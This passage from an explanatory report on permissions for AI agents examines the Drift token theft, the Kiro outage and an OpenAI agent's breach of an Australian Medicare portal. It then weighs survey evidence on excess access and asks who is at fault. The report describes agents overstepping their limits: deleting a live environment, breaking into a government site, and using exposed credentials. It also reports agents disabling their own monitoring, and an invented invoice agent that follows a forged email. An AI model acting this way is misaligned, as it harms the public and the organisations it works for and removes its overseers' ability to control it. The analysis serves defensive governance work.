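| NIST's agent overlays and identity project | None; unfinished | None yet | None yet | None yet |

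## What have real incidents shown about these controls?

Three incidents have enough public documentation to examine closely: the theft of access tokens from a sales chatbot in August 2025, an AWS outage that December, and an AI agent's entry into an Australian government website in June 2026. Nobody can rerun an incident with a control added, so any claim about what a control would have changed is an inference. Published incidents are also a skewed sample, because when a review removes a permission before anyone misuses it, there is no incident to report.

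### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells an AI chatbot called Drift (the name is unrelated to permission drift), which companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Google's analysts knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

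The attacker took an AI product's credentials and ran an ordinary script with them; no AI agent misbehaved. The connection existed only where a customer had set it up, so someone at each customer had presumably approved it. The theft required no new permissions, so a permission-drift alert would not have fired.

The attacker searched the exported data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main aim. An access reviewer would probably have seen a harmless-sounding entry such as "read support cases" and would not have known that people had typed passwords into some of the cases. Scanning the data for secrets would have revealed more about the risk than reviewing the permission.

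The attacker deleted the query jobs behind the exports, but the logs survived. Customers could search them for Drift connection activity from unfamiliar IP addresses, including exit points of the Tor anonymity network. The logs didn't show who was using the connection, and Google knows the attacker only by the tracking label UNC6395.

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue that day, 12 days after the earliest known theft. Working with Salesforce, it revoked all of Drift's active tokens. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers in the notice to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft. Until Google made the theft public on 26 August, customers relying only on the notice would have had little reason to search their logs.

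The control most likely to have prevented the theft was tying each token to the machines allowed to use it. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's servers, the attacker would also have needed control of one of those servers. Short expiry times would have helped less if the attacker also held refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. An alert on bulk exports from a new address wouldn't have stopped the first export, but it might have shortened the 12 days.

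### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, work on a problem without intervention. Its sources were four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

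Amazon confirmed the outage but rejected the explanation, blaming "misconfigured access controls" instead. It said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

The two accounts are compatible. A role allowed its holder to delete a live environment, and an agent with that role decided to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer could have done the same damage, but an engineer asked to fix a small fault might have hesitated to delete everything. Whoever sets an agent's permissions has to assume that it may use any of them.

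Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. The Verge adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push changes, and PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes Amazon as saying that the tool requests authorisation by default before any action. It is unclear why neither check stopped the deletion.

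Amazon hasn't said who approved the role and never published its internal report, so outsiders can't check what the logs showed. They also don't know how quickly anyone noticed the problem. The interruption lasted thirteen hours, but repairs may have taken up most of that time.

AWS advises customers to give each type of agent a dedicated role. A Kiro role that could not delete live environments would probably have prevented the outage, even if the engineer's access had stayed too broad. Comparing the engineer's role with an approved baseline might also have exposed the error beforehand.

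Amazon instead made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it saw a missing approval as part of the cause. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer sees. A request to "resolve the Cost Explorer fault" would look routine unless it also mentioned deletion.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, which the agency runs. The agent used an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task, part of internal training and evaluation, was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to the company's statement, reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty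 finding the figure and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

Services Australia had not given the agent an account, a role or a token. The agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. A reviewer at Services Australia could have checked every permission in the agency and found no sign of the problem. The access open to review was at OpenAI, where an experimental model could use the live internet. OpenAI hasn't named whoever approved that access.

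Emails and text messages later presented to parliament show how slowly the news spread. All but the last row of the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last row comes from Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
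| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
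| 23 September | The prime minister announces it | 96 |

OpenAI found the breach only because a separate incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face, led it to search billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's records were therefore good enough to reconstruct one night's activity weeks later, but apparently nothing had alerted anyone at the time.

OpenAI also gave two different accounts of what those records showed. In an email on 10 September, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But its public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to the text Gibson reproduces. OpenAI may have examined the records more closely in between. An agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to replace those credentials, so investigators should treat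 a first report of "no evidence" as provisional.

Blocking live internet access during training would have prevented the breach, and OpenAI has since introduced controls to do so. An alert might also have prevented it. Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If a monitor had paused the run after those failed attempts, the agent would not have reached the portal. The invoice agent's denial on day 20 was similar, in that a refused edit led to a new permission.

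A staffed contact point in Australia could have saved most of the 35 hours that the email sat unread, a short delay compared with the 83 days before OpenAI sent it. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A deadline of a few days could have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident.

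### An instruction is not a grant

OpenAI had asked for a statistic, and the agent treated the task as permission to use any method to find it. The invoice agent made a similar mistake on day 20, when it treated an emailed request as a reason to edit a supplier's record.

OpenAI's search also found less clear-cut cases at other Australian agencies. Its agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health agency's reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. A crime-mapping site in New South Wales gives credentials to every visitor's browser, and it returned operational logs when an OpenAI model made requests through the site. The credentials worked in both cases, but that doesn't establish that anyone had approved their use.

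The wording of a task should therefore not be able to extend the permissions that a gateway checks. For example, instructing the invoice agent to "resolve every unmatched invoice" gives it a goal but no new permissions.

The same rule should protect the logs. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent can weaken monitoring only if its own permissions, or those of the people it works for, allow it.

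The logging system therefore needs a separate owner, such as the security team in the invented company. The Drift theft offers some support for this, since the attacker could delete query jobs but left the logs intact, presumably because the stolen tokens couldn't be used to delete them. Separate ownership slows down engineers who have a good reason to change what the system records, so the security team has to answer their requests quickly or they will look for workarounds.

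### Does excess access cause more incidents?

Three cases can't show how much a company would gain by tightening its agents' access. Teleport (2026), a company that sells access controls, interviewed 205 security chiefs, security architects and platform leaders for a survey that seems to offer a figure. Organisations with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76%, against 17% for those with least-privilege controls. Teleport concludes that least privilege "can reduce AI-related incident rates by up to 4.5x".

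Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Across the whole sample, 59% reported or suspected an incident, according to Teleport's newswire release. If every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, that overall rate implies that about 146 had over-privileged AI and about 59 had least-privilege AI, and that about 10 of those 59 reported or suspected an incident. With a group that small, the true rate for least privilege could plausibly be from 9% to 28%, which is still far below 76%.

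But a real difference between the groups doesn't show that excess access caused it. Companies that use AI heavily may have both more excess access and more incidents. A company with 300 agents connected to live systems has more that can go wrong than one with two, and less time to set each agent's permissions carefully.

Heavy use could account for a good part of the gap, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't account for all of it. If 85% of heavy users and 10% of light users had incidents, whatever access their agents held, Teleport's figures would require 88% of the over-privileged group to be heavy users, but only 9% of the least-privilege group. An imbalance that large seems unlikely.

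The order of events is also uncertain. After an incident, investigators look closely at the agent's permissions and often find too many. A company with no incident may have just as much excess access but say it follows least privilege because nobody has checked. The same people answered both questions, and the overall count includes incidents they only suspected.

Another result from the survey shows why these figures may not reflect cause and effect. Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) found an incident rate of 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments, against 33% among the others. A company is unlikely to halve its incidents just by becoming less confident. Confident companies may use AI more, and so may companies that give it more access.

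Access was the survey's best predictor of incidents, more predictive than industry, maturity or confidence, according to a Teleport statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. That would help an insurer decide which companies to inspect first, but a company can't use it to estimate how many incidents it would avoid by removing permissions.

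A staged rollout would be a better test. The invented company could tighten its several hundred agents' permissions in random order over a year, then compare the agents whose permissions had been tightened with those still waiting. Serious incidents might be too rare for this comparison, so it could also send forged emails to dummy suppliers' mailboxes and record how many led to a harmful change.

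There is still good reason to think least privilege prevents some incidents, because an agent that can't delete a live environment can't cause an outage by deleting one. The survey doesn't establish how large the benefit is. Least privilege inside Services Australia would not have kept out an agent that entered through a fault in a public page.

### Who did it, and who is at fault?

Delegation records and tamper-evident logs help establish which person or program took an action. But people can agree on every entry and still disagree about who had a duty to prevent the action, or who has to answer for the damage.

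In the Kiro dispute, Amazon and its critics agree on which service failed and, broadly, that the access was excessive. They disagree about whether to blame the engineer's settings or the agent's decision, a question GeekWire describes as "who — or what — is responsible". A complete log might show that Kiro sent the deletion command under a particular engineer's role, but not whether that engineer, the person who configured the role, or the managers who hadn't required a second approval should have prevented it.

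OpenAI had identified its own model as the source of the Australian breach before the public heard about it. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the model, which rules out the common argument over whether the developer or the deployer is responsible. But Services Australia's site accepted commands from strangers, so people could still argue over how far the agency's own security was at fault.

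Criminal law is also difficult to apply, because many offences depend on intent and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. The government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny. Such laws generally punish an organisation for not taking adequate steps to prevent something, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone there intended it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers criminal offences and reporting duties.

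If the invoice agent's edit had sent money to a fraudster, the company would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Its records identify the agent, the engineer and the sponsor, but the company would need other evidence to decide who was at fault.

| Party | Reason it might be at fault | Evidence needed beyond the action log |
|---|---|---|
| The forger | Sent the email in order to steal money | The email's origin and the bank account's owner |
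| The engineer | Gave the agent a permission without approval | The company's rules, and whether the engineer had been trained in them |
| The company | Let one engineer widen access to payment data alone | Its access settings and any earlier warnings |
| Priya | Ignored an alert that she received in time | When the alert arrived, and whether she was on duty |
| The model's developer | Sold a model that follows instructions in untrusted emails | Its tests, its published warnings and the contract |

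More than one party can be at fault. The forger's guilt doesn't excuse the company for letting an agent both edit bank details and draft payments, and the supplier will still expect to be paid.

If Priya had approved the permission on day 20, the approval on file wouldn't show whether she was careless either. That would depend on what the request contained and how many others she had to decide that day, so the company should keep the text of each request exactly as the approver saw it.
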